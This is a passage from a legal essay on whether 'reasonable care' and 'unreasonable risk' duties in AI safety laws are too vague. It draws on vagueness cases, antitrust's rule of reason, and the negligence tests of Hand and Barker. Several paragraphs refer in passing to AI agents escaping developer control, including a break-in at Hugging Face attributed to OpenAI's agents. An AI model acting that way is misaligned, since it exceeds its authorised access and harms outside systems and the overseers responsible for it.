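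Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed that this could happen. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), he wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the law has many instances where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" how a jury will later judge a matter of degree. He gave the example of homicide, where the same act can be murder, manslaughter or misadventure depending on how dangerous it was in the circumstances the killer knew about. The Court upheld the Act, though it overturned the convictions because of errors in the jury instructions.

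A year later Holmes wrote an opinion that went the other way, *International Harvester Co. of America v. Com. of Kentucky*. Courts in three Kentucky counties had fined a maker of farm machinery for agreeing with other companies to raise prices above the machines' "real value", which Kentucky's highest court had defined as the price they would fetch under fair competition and normal market conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could make businesses judge what counts as an undue restraint of trade, but couldn't "exact gifts that mankind does not possess" by making them guess the market value of their goods under conditions that did not exist.

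In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the government had prosecuted a St. Louis grocer over the price of sugar under a First World War food-control law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the war did not suspend the relevant constitutional guarantees and that the law set no ascertainable standard of guilt. A grocer could not tell whether a reasonable price was one that covered its costs, earned its usual profit or matched the price at the shop next door. Judges who had tried to apply the law had reached conflicting results.

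The Sherman Act and the sugar law both depended on an idea of reasonableness, so that word cannot explain the difference. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Court said that open-ended wording generally survives a vagueness challenge if it has a settled common-law meaning or a technical meaning known in the trade. Judges had been deciding restraint-of-trade cases for centuries before Congress used the phrase, and later antitrust cases defined it in much more detail. Grocers had no comparable body of law to help them work out the right price for sugar.

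An intent requirement can make up for some of the missing history. In *United States v. National Dairy Products* (1963), the Court upheld a ban on "unreasonably low prices" as applied to a company accused of selling milk below cost to destroy its competitors. The statute covered only sales made for that purpose, and a company that sells at a loss to ruin a rival can hardly claim it had no warning that this might be illegal.

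AI developers can rely on the common law for the meaning of "reasonable care", but they have far less trade practice to consult than turpentine dealers did. That is changing, partly because large developers must now publish frameworks that courts can compare. A duty of care enacted in 2028 would therefore be harder to attack as vague than one enacted in the same words in 2024.

### Modern cases about reasonableness

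The closest modern comparison is probably data security, where companies also have to protect computer systems against attackers whose methods keep changing. *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) arose after hackers broke into a hotel company's network three times in 2008 and 2009. The Federal Trade Commission sued the company under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices. It alleged that the hackers had taken payment-card details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. It also alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. Wyndham replied that nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

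The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead. It held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, not to a list of required measures. The statute calls for comparing costs and benefits, because a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The court accepted that this test left some borderline cases unclear but didn't think Wyndham's was one of them, especially after the second attack. The agency had also published a security guide for businesses and complaints against other companies with similar failings.

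California could use the same reasoning if it ever enforced a duty of care against a developer that, like OpenAI, had allegedly lost control of its agents dozens of times. The developer might plausibly say it had no notice the first time, but by the tenth it would know its containment was failing, whatever it thought "reasonable" meant. The argument would depend on how many of those incidents came before the break-in at Hugging Face.

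*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) is often cited against reasonableness standards, though the court rejected an agency's order and didn't hold a statute vague. An employee of a medical laboratory had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. The Federal Trade Commission ordered the laboratory to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, assumed that the laboratory's carelessness was an unfair practice but threw out the order because it didn't specify what LabMD had to do. If the agency later accused the company of disobeying the order, each side would call an expert to say what was reasonable, and a judge would have to decide from that testimony whether to punish the company.

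A legislature can therefore write "reasonable" into a statute more safely than a judge can write it into an injunction. People must obey statutes in situations that legislators cannot foresee, whereas a judge issues an order to one company after hearing evidence about its conduct. This matters for the suits to restrain OpenAI, even though state courts don't have to follow *LabMD*. An order to "take reasonable care in testing agents" would invite the same objection, unlike an order to cut test machines off from the internet and keep a person on watch. The Supreme Court showed a similar dislike of open-ended commands in *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), although it relied on the wording of the Clean Water Act.

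The most useful precedent for New York is the Second Circuit's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). The case concerns a 2021 state law that requires gun makers and sellers to "establish and utilize reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from being sold or used unlawfully in the state. The law separately makes them liable if they knowingly or recklessly endanger the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. A trade association and 14 companies sued before anyone had enforced the law against them. They argued that the law didn't specify which controls would be enough, and that New York courts had never recognised a duty on gun makers to control what other people do with guns.

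The court rejected the challenge. It called reasonableness a well-established legal standard used in a wide range of statutes, and noted that the law gave examples, such as screening to prevent sales to straw purchasers, who buy guns for someone else. On 15 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (docket, *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Letitia James*, 2026). That refusal leaves the ruling in place but doesn't mean the justices agree with it.

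The parallel with AI is close, because a duty to prevent critical harm would also require a company to take precautions against strangers who misuse its product. The gun makers were subject to their duty even though the common law hadn't previously imposed one. But the ruling settles only that the law has some valid applications. Judge Dennis Jacobs, who joined the result reluctantly, stressed that companies could still challenge particular uses of the law, though he was mainly concerned with a federal statute that shields gun makers from many lawsuits. A bill that required only "appropriate safeguards" and gave no examples would lack one of the two things the court relied on.

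### When the law affects speech

The best recent precedent for developers is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* on 12 March 2026. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. One provision bars a business from using a child's personal information in a way that it knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or "well-being". Other provisions allow certain uses of data only if the business can show a compelling reason why the use is in "the best interests of children".

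The court held that these provisions were probably too vague. California had given clear examples of detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The judges were more worried about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, which the statute neither included nor ruled out. A business with millions of young users might be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material. The words "reason to know" didn't fix the vagueness, because a company can't know that it is causing a material detriment if it can't tell what counts as one.

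California also argued that "best interests" has a long history in family law, where judges use it to decide child custody. The court replied that a family judge applies the phrase to one child after hearing evidence about that child's life, whereas an online business would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. An established legal phrase may therefore become unclear when a legislature uses it in a new setting. Developers will surely quote the court's reply to argue that "reasonable care" is too vague.

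It is hard to tell how much the effect on speech contributed to the result. The court cited the rule that vague laws need closer scrutiny when they affect speech, but most of its reasoning would apply to any business regulation. The Design Code failed even though it carries only civil penalties, of up to $7,500 per affected child. The Ninth Circuit was also more willing than the Second to block provisions before they were enforced, so a clause that survives an early challenge in New York could fail one in California.

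Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the ruling is preliminary and that the case has gone back to the district court. Marmor's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026) points out that the ruling could still affect other states, because their design codes use the same terms. One of the blocked provisions also required "appropriate safeguards", the phrase in New York's first RAISE text, but the court objected to other words and did not discuss that phrase.

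xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has so far had less success against a California law about AI itself. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a model. In early March 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles, Jesus Bernal, refused to block it, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. The judge conceded that "high-level summary" is not perfectly clear by itself, but twelve listed topics follow it. xAI objected that the list isn't exhaustive. The judge answered that a statute can be clear enough with no list at all, so an incomplete one was probably sufficient. xAI also said that it didn't know what "dataset" meant, a word it had used with ease throughout its own complaint.

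Judge Bernal faulted xAI for its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). xAI had brought an as-applied challenge, so it needed evidence about its own systems. It has appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

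These cases suggest that the transparency laws may face a stricter vagueness test than the duties of care they replaced. A law that makes a company write and publish a document regulates speech more directly than one that makes it contain its agents. In an earlier round of the NetChoice litigation, the Ninth Circuit held that California could not make businesses report on whether their services risked "material detriment to children", partly because the requirement forced them to give opinions. A developer could make the same objection to describing catastrophic risks under SB 53. California would reply that SB 53 defines those risks, and that Bernal treated training-data summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection. Developers could also argue that releasing a model is itself speech, but that argument would be harder to make against a rule about testing or security.

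### Which words are most exposed

**"Reasonable care"** is the disputed phrase least likely to be held too vague. The best argument against it is the family-law argument from *NetChoice*, since juries also decide negligence cases one at a time. But reasonable care has always been a rule for people who must act before they know what will happen, including manufacturers whose products reach millions of strangers. SB 1047 also listed four considerations for judging it. A facial challenge would almost certainly fail. A company that had followed its industry's best practice and was sued over a danger nobody had identified might win an as-applied challenge, but a court would more likely find that it had taken reasonable care.

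**"Unreasonable risk"** is somewhat weaker against a vagueness challenge, especially in a ban on releasing a model, because the ban describes a result to avoid without giving guidance on what to do. Developers would cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. But the Court said it didn't doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did, and it quoted *Nash* in support, according to the *Nash v. United States* page on the case-law site Go Syfert.

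The ban would probably survive because releasing a particular model is something a company actually does. But the risk depends on what other people later do with the model, and a developer could compare predicting that to guessing prices in Kentucky's imaginary market. The comparison would be weak if the company's own tests had shown that the model could help somebody build a weapon, and stronger if the danger came from an ability that no existing test could detect.

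**"Foreseeable and material risk"**, from the definition of catastrophic risk in the surviving laws, bears a closer, though mostly superficial, resemblance to the language that failed in *NetChoice*. The Ninth Circuit mainly had difficulty with what counted as a harm to well-being, a problem SB 53 largely avoids through its numerical thresholds and listed routes to harm. How likely the harm has to be remains uncertain, but *Nash* allows that kind of question of degree. The phrase also has a narrower role than a duty of care, since it mainly determines which risks a developer must address in its framework. A challenge would be most likely to succeed if it came from a company accused of making a misleading statement about such a risk, because the stricter test for speech would then apply.

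The phrase "other grave harms" is the most open to a vagueness challenge. SB 1047 defined critical harm by listing mass casualties from certain weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed by a model with little human oversight, with a $500 million damage threshold for the last two. It then added "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity", with no numerical threshold or list of causes. A developer could not tell whether this covered a stolen election, the collapse of a bank or a leak of military secrets, or how to compare any of those with a death toll. A company deciding whether to release a model would need to know which harms to test for before it could judge whether their risk was reasonable.

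Even so, a court might not strike the phrase down. Federal judges have to consider any narrower reading that a state court or enforcement agency offers, and they could rely on the words "comparable severity" to limit the phrase to physical harm or property damage on the scale of the listed examples. If no narrower reading worked, California law lets a court remove an invalid provision when the rest of the statute can operate without it and the Legislature would have preferred the rest to no statute at all. The listed harms make sense without the catch-all, so a successful challenge would probably have removed one line of the definition and left the duty of care in force.

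## What antitrust courts did with "restraint of trade"

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Congress did not define the phrase, so judges had to keep working out its meaning after *Nash* upheld the Act. They have done so for more than 130 years, so antitrust is a good place to see how courts treat open-ended words once they agree to enforce them. The Supreme Court took about fifty years to settle on a firm rule against price-fixing, and it later abandoned some other firm rules.

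### From every restraint to unreasonable restraints

The U.S. Supreme Court began by taking "every" literally. In *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* (1897), a group of western railroads had agreed on freight rates and defended the rates as reasonable. The Court held, five to four, that the Act banned all restraints of trade, reasonable or not. The next year it reached the same result for another railroad agreement because the two agreements were so similar.

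Read that way, the Act would also ban a partnership between two shopkeepers who used to compete. William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, suggested a way around the problem in *Addyston Pipe* (1898), a case about pipe makers who had rigged their bids. As Kovacic, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, explains, Taft separated agreements whose "sole object" was to restrain competition from restrictions that were "merely ancillary" to some useful purpose. For example, a bakery owner's promise not to open another bakery next door after selling the first restrains trade, but few people would buy the bakery without it.

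The U.S. Supreme Court ended the literal reading in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911). Chief Justice Edward White wrote that courts should read the Act "in the light of reason" and that it prohibits only unreasonable or undue restraints. Cleary Gottlieb's *Vertical Restraints* (2017) quotes his view that Congress had deliberately avoided a precise definition. White had made much the same argument in dissent in 1897. New justices probably contributed as much to his success as new reasoning, because only one member of the 1897 majority, John Marshall Harlan, was still on the Court. Harlan agreed with breaking up Standard Oil but, according to Lewis's *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (2022), criticised the majority for straying from the statute's clear language.

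A company could learn little more from "unreasonable" than it had from "restraint of trade." The Court added some detail in *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918). A grain exchange had barred its members from changing the price they offered for certain grain between the afternoon session and the next morning. The Court upheld the rule, and Justice Louis Brandeis listed the facts judges should consider, including the nature of the business, its condition before and after the restraint, the restraint's history and purpose, and its actual or probable effect. His list is the classic statement of the rule of reason, the test that weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. A company would know from the list what evidence to collect but would have little idea whether that evidence was good enough, because Brandeis gave the facts no order or weight.

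For some practices, the Court eventually stopped asking whether the restraint was reasonable. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), major oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to stop it from pushing down prices. They argued that they were responding to ruinous competition during the Depression. The Court refused to consider this argument and held that price-fixing between competitors is illegal per se, meaning that proof of the agreement is enough to establish a violation. The Court exaggerated when it said it had followed this principle "without deviation" for over forty years. In *Appalachian Coals* (1933), it had allowed competing coal producers to sell through a joint agency after looking for harm to competition and finding none.

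The Court explained its reason for per se rules most clearly in *Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), a case about doctors who had agreed on maximum fees. The Court condemns a practice automatically once experience lets it "predict with confidence" that the rule of reason would condemn it. Such a rule will occasionally ban a harmless agreement, but it lets companies know what is illegal and spares courts a long trial about each industry.

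Judges also narrowed the rule of reason by deciding which benefits count. A society of professional engineers had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. *Rule or Reason?* (Carrier and Lemley, 2025) explains that the question is whether a restraint promotes competition, and that a private group can't defend one by arguing that competition is bad for its industry. "Reasonable" therefore has a much narrower meaning in antitrust than in ordinary speech.

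### Rules that the Court took back

In *Schwinn* (1967), the Court held that it was per se illegal for a bicycle maker to restrict where or to whom distributors resold bicycles they had bought from it. The Court applied the rule of reason to the same restriction if the maker kept ownership until the final sale.

The rule lasted ten years. Sylvania, a television maker with 1% or 2% of national sales, had limited the number of shops that sold its sets and approved the location of each. A San Francisco retailer that wanted to sell in Sacramento claimed that the policy broke the Act. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), the Court overruled *Schwinn*, partly because the effect on competition didn't depend on who owned the goods. It also accepted scholars' economic argument that a restriction like Sylvania's reduces competition between shops selling the same brand but can help a weak brand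 compete with stronger ones. A shop is more likely to advertise and demonstrate an unfamiliar television if customers can't then buy it for less at another shop nearby.

The rule in *Dr. Miles* lasted much longer. In 1911, six weeks before *Standard Oil*, the Court held that a maker of patent medicines could not set minimum resale prices for its products. The Court overruled that decision 96 years later in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007), after a maker of women's accessories stopped supplying a Texas shop that discounted its goods by 20%. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Leegin* traces the *Dr. Miles* rule to an old common-law doctrine against restricting what owners do with their property, rather than to any finding about economic effects.

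In *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices relied on respected economists who thought the per se rule against minimum resale prices was inappropriate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had both recommended replacing the rule, and cases decided since its adoption, including *Sylvania*, had undermined its reasoning. The dissenters replied that nothing had changed enough to justify overruling a decision that businesses relied on. According to the Federalist Society, the majority treated the Sherman Act as a "common-law statute", which courts can develop as economic knowledge changes. States did not have to follow the ruling in their own laws, and in 2009 Maryland passed a law that kept minimum resale prices illegal there.

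Both abandoned rules depended on legal form, such as who owned the bicycle, which had little to do with the harm. The ban on price-fixing between competitors has lasted better because almost nobody thinks cartels are good for customers. But the law could move back toward fixed rules. *The Radical Challenge to the Antitrust Order* (Crane 2024) describes a movement that wants to replace much of the rule of reason with bright-line prohibitions and give Congress and agencies more of the work judges now do.

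### Who must prove what

Courts now apply the rule of reason in steps, with the burden of proof shifting between the two sides. In the version that both sides accepted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), the plaintiff must first prove that the practice substantially harms competition in a defined market. If it does, the defendant must show that the practice also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by proving that the defendant could reasonably have achieved that benefit with less harm.

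At the first step, a plaintiff can prove harm to competition directly, with evidence of higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, by showing that the defendant has market power and offering some evidence that the practice hurts competition. The plaintiff must usually define the market too, although the U.S. Supreme Court requires less precision when competitors have agreed not to compete.

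*American Express* shows how demanding the first step can be. The company's contracts prohibited shops from encouraging customers to pay with a cheaper card. The federal government and several states sued, and after a seven-week trial a judge ruled for them because the contracts had led to higher fees for shops. The Supreme Court ruled for American Express, five to four, because higher fees for shops were not enough to show harm to competition. A card network serves shops and cardholders together, and higher fees from shops help pay for cardholders' rewards. The plaintiffs needed evidence that the contracts had raised the total cost of transactions above a competitive level, reduced the number of transactions, or otherwise harmed competition. Without it, they lost before American Express had to justify its contracts.

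College athletes succeeded at all three steps in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021). They challenged limits on what colleges could offer them, and the trial judge found that the association had used its power as a buyer of athletic talent to hold down their compensation. *Alston Antitrust Case* (Hovenkamp, 2021) explains that the association then had to justify its limits. It argued that fans value amateur sport, but the athletes showed that colleges could preserve this appeal without restricting education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ruling in the athletes' favour. It said that a business need not choose the least restrictive method available, but that these limits were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary".

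Neither opinion explains what happens if the athletes fail at the third step, leaving a practice whose harm and good can't be separated. Carrier and Lemley argue that the court must then weigh the harm against the good, since that was the original purpose of the rule of reason. Only some federal appeals courts include this as a fourth step. The Ninth Circuit did so in Epic Games v. Apple (2023), but it treated the weighing as little more than a brief confirmation that Apple had won at step three.

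Commentators disagree about how serious this confusion is. Feldman argues that competing versions of the modern test have created a new "sea of doubt", Taft's phrase from his warning about judges who weigh the value of competition. *Moving Beyond Caricature and Characterization* instead describes a set of structured tests guided by economic principles. Carrier (2019), in *The Four-Step Rule of Reason*, denied that the analysis was indeterminate, yet six years later he and Lemley called the state of the law "a mess". These views conflict less than they appear to. So few cases get past the first step that lawyers can often predict who will win, even though they can't be sure what the last step is.

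### Weak standard or weak cases?

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, searched for federal antitrust decisions between February 1999 and May 2009 that mentioned the rule of reason (Carrier 2009, *The Rule of Reason*). He found 738, of which 222 were final rulings under the test. Plaintiffs failed at the test's first step in 215 of the 222, or 96.8%, and defendants won 221. The only winning plaintiff was the federal government, which had challenged Visa and MasterCard rules that stopped member banks from issuing rival cards.

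The count began with Carrier's *The Real Rule of Reason* (1999), which covered 1977 to 1999. Carrier and Lemley report an update that runs to February 2021.

| Period | Final rulings | Failed at the first step | Court weighed harm against benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1999 | 495 | 418 (84%) | 20 |
| 1999–2009 | 222 | 215 (97%) | 5 |
| 2009–2021 | 180 | 176 (98%) | 1 |
| All | 897 | 809 (90%) | 26 |

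Carrier and Lemley's introduction applies the 97% figure to the whole modern era, but their footnotes give 90% for 1977 to 2021. The 97% figure is right only for the years since 1999.

These numbers leave out many of the best claims, so they don't show that the rule of reason is too weak to stop anybody. Carrier counted only final rulings, so a case drops out if the judge refuses to dismiss it and the defendant then pays to settle. He also left out jury verdicts that judges did not discuss in a reported decision. The clearest violations, such as price-fixing, are not counted either, because they fall under the per se rule. Successful private plaintiffs in antitrust cases also recover three times their losses, which makes even a doubtful claim tempting to bring.

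There is also evidence that judges became harder to convince. The failure rate rose from 84% to 97% while the Supreme Court was moving practices out of the per se category. That shift should, if anything, have brought some stronger claims under the rule of reason. Carrier and Lemley accept that plaintiffs may bring too many weak cases, but they also blame judges' general scepticism about antitrust claims. They point to strict requirements for defining a market and for pleading a plausible case before the plaintiff has seen the defendant's documents. In 66 of the 215 failures in Carrier's 2009 study, the court found that the defendant lacked market power and didn't discuss the practice's actual effects.

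The figures show that courts decide very few rule of reason cases by comparing harm and benefit. They don't show how much of the failure rate comes from bad claims and how much from difficult proof. A high failure rate at the first step also doesn't mean that companies ignore the law, since some avoid risky agreements on their lawyers' advice and never appear in a case.

### The middle path for mergers

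Merger law lets the government prove the first step of its case with numbers. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Courts usually apply those words before the merger happens, so they must predict whether it will harm competition.

In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second and third largest commercial banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge. Together they would have had at least 30% of the local market, and the two largest banks' combined share would have risen from 44% to 59%. The Supreme Court held that a merger is illegal if it produces a company with an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless the companies clearly show that it won't harm competition. The Court declined to name the smallest undue share, but said that 30% was clearly enough.

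The Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department have since turned this idea into numerical thresholds. Their December 2023 guidelines, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* still describes, measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves either an index above 1,800 or a merged company with more than 30% of the market.

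Suppose six companies have shares of 25%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10%. The index is 625 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 1,850. If the two smallest companies merge, their combined share of 20% contributes 400 points instead of 200, so the index rises by 200 to 2,050. The 2023 guidelines presume that this merger is illegal. The 2010 guidelines would not have, because their presumption applied only if the merger raised the index by more than 200 points, to a level above 2,500. Congress did not change the Clayton Act between the two versions.

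The companies can rebut the presumption. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the government relied on two coal producers' past sales to challenge their merger. The Supreme Court allowed the merger because one producer had already promised most of its remaining coal to existing customers, so its past market share overstated its ability to compete in the future.

Merger guidelines don't bind judges, but judges often borrow from them. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that courts had cited the new version almost entirely for principles that earlier versions also contained, most prominently the presumption based on concentration. The effect of even an exact number depends on how officials use it. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* argues that strict enforcement of the Justice Department's 1982 thresholds made merger law unusually predictable.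 In 1984 the department kept the thresholds but added that market shares were "only the starting point", and enforcement became much looser.

Economists can also test whether the thresholds work. Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, used simulated mergers and found that a presumption based only on the change in the index might detect some price increases better than the 2023 thresholds.

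### What to expect from AI cases

Judges applying a duty of care to AI developers will probably build an ordered test too. Much like Brandeis's list, SB 1047's four considerations for reasonable care identified relevant facts without ranking or weighting them. In a case about the Hugging Face break-in, the state might first have to identify a danger and a precaution that OpenAI left out. OpenAI might answer that it had to remove some protections to find out what its models could do. The state could then argue that testing on machines disconnected from the internet would have produced the same information more safely. If the state proved that, the judge might never have to weigh the value of the research against the risk.

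Judges are more likely than juries to produce ordered tests, so California's unfair-competition cases are a promising source of them, as are rulings on whether a negligence claim is strong enough to go to trial.

The burden of proof will decide many of these cases. The claimant or the state normally bears it, but the developer has most of the test results and internal logs. As in *American Express*, a plaintiff could prove something worrying and still lose because the court required a different measurement. A state might show that a model answers difficult questions about making biological weapons. The developer would reply that what matters is how much the model adds to what people can already learn from textbooks, search engines and other companies' models. The choice of that baseline could matter as much as market definition does in antitrust, and a legislature that wants a different result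 may have to write it into the statute.

A court would also have to decide which benefits can make a risk reasonable. Better medical research seems a strong candidate, but beating a competitor to release seems a weak one because almost any developer could use that excuse. The engineers' case suggests that judges will exclude some arguments instead of weighing them, but they will need to base those exclusions on the particular AI statute or on negligence law.

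Courts will probably be slow to adopt firm rules for AI. When the government accused Microsoft of illegally tying its web browser to Windows, the D.C. Circuit refused in 2001 to apply the existing per se rule against tying, because courts had too little experience with that kind of software. Carrier and Lemley complain that courts now avoid per se rules whenever familiar conduct appears in a new industry. Early AI defendants can therefore expect a full inquiry even when their conduct looks careless. The fate of *Schwinn* also suggests that a rule treating "released" and "internal" models differently would be hard to defend if both could break into the same outside computers.

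The comparison with antitrust has a serious limit. Antitrust courts have had thousands of cases to learn from, and they could tolerate taking ten years to correct *Schwinn* and 96 to correct *Dr. Miles*. A catastrophe caused by AI may produce only a few cases or none, and a court that waits for experience might get it only after the disaster the law was meant to prevent. *Alston* warned that wrongly condemning a useful business practice is especially harmful, but when the risk is catastrophic, wrongly allowing a dangerous practice could be much worse.

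Merger law is the closer comparison because judges in merger cases also act on predictions. But economists can check those predictions against what happened to prices after earlier mergers. Nobody has a similar record linking a model's test scores or training compute to mass casualties. Courts will have more past cases to draw on for smaller failures, such as escaped agents and break-ins, if lawsuits over them reach judgment instead of settling. A firm rule about isolating test systems could develop years before one about how much catastrophic risk a developer may take.

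## What courts did with "unreasonably dangerous" products

American courts have long had to decide how much danger a company may create, in lawsuits brought by people hurt by cars, machines and medicines. From 1965, many of these cases depended on whether a product was "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase close to the "unreasonable risk" in the AI clauses that legislators dropped. Most courts came to ask whether the maker could have designed the product to be safer at an acceptable cost. Judges had already asked much the same question in negligence cases, and the best-known version comes from a dispute over a sunken barge.

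### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had not secured its mooring lines properly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs at the scene had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard the barge to notice the leak. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the breakaway and later made up a story about his absence. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, which would reduce what it could recover.

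Hand reviewed a century of cases and found no general rule about unattended barges. He thought there couldn't be one, because the danger changes with the weather and how crowded the harbour is. The owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

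Hand put no figures into this formula. Suppose an unattended barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking loose on an ordinary working day and would then do $50,000 of damage. The expected loss, P times L, is $50. If an attendant would cost $30 a day, an owner who doesn't hire one is negligent. If the attendant would cost $80, the owner may leave the barge unattended. If a storm raises the chance to 1 in 200, the expected loss rises to $250, and the owner needs the attendant at either price.

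The comparison should count only the harm that the precaution would prevent, which the algebra doesn't make clear. Hand found that an attendant would not have stopped the *Anna C* from breaking loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored him. He could only have kept it from sinking afterwards. If an attendant who costs $30 a day prevents half of an expected $50 daily loss, he saves only $25 and isn't worth hiring. Hand divided the actual losses in a similar way. The owner recovered all of the collision damage but had to bear a third of the sinking damage.

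The court held only that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours in daylight, unless the attendant had a good excuse. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and judges usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done. But the likelihood and severity of harm and the burden of precautions are still the main things courts consider in negligence cases. For an AI developer, likelihood will usually be the hardest of the three to estimate.

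### Why industry custom is not a complete defence

A company accused of carelessness often replies that its competitors do the same. Hand had addressed that argument 15 years earlier. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug received them because the only radios aboard, which belonged to the masters, weren't working. Other tows had taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening forecast.

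In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radios, even though only one towing line did so. He accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable prudence, but said it is never the measure of it, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave a tug warnings it could not get any other way.

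In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand said that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't. Because some operators had thought radios necessary, he was willing to conclude that they were right and the rest too slack. The case is sometimes wrongly cited as if he had condemned a universal custom. In *Carroll Towing* he gave custom more weight, suggesting that it might control whether a barge needs an attendant at night.

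Courts still follow the rule. Go Syfert's list of later citations includes a 2013 decision by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, that even formal industry standards don't settle whether a defendant was negligent. An AI developer that tests agents the way its competitors do therefore has good evidence of reasonable care, but a jury could still find against it. That evidence is much weaker if even one competitor already uses a cheap and effective safeguard that the developer doesn't. OpenAI would have had trouble relying on custom in a case about the Hugging Face break-in if another large developer had been keeping its test machines off the internet.

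### From "unreasonably dangerous" to a safer design

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the maker was careless. In 1965, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, dropped that requirement for many products in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Section 402A made a seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller had taken all possible care. The Institute's Restatements set out the common law as rules, which courts may adopt or ignore.

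Under the official comments, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous, because everybody knows it makes people drunk, but whiskey containing a poisonous amount of fusel oil is.

California's Supreme Court soon found the phrase misleading. In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson* (1972), a metal clasp broke in a bread truck during a collision, and the loose trays threw the driver through the windshield. The court held that he didn't need to prove the truck was "unreasonably dangerous", because a jury might think this required proof that the maker was careless. California juries then had to decide whether a product was "defective" with little explanation of what the word meant.

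The court supplied a test for design defects in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site when the load began to shift. He jumped out, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and a seat belt. The court held that he could prove a design defect in either of two ways.

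Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in another reasonably foreseeable way. Under the **risk-benefit test**, the claimant need only prove that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what costs and disadvantages that design would have had. These are roughly Hand's variables, but the court put the burden of proof on the maker instead of the claimant because the maker has most of the technical evidence.

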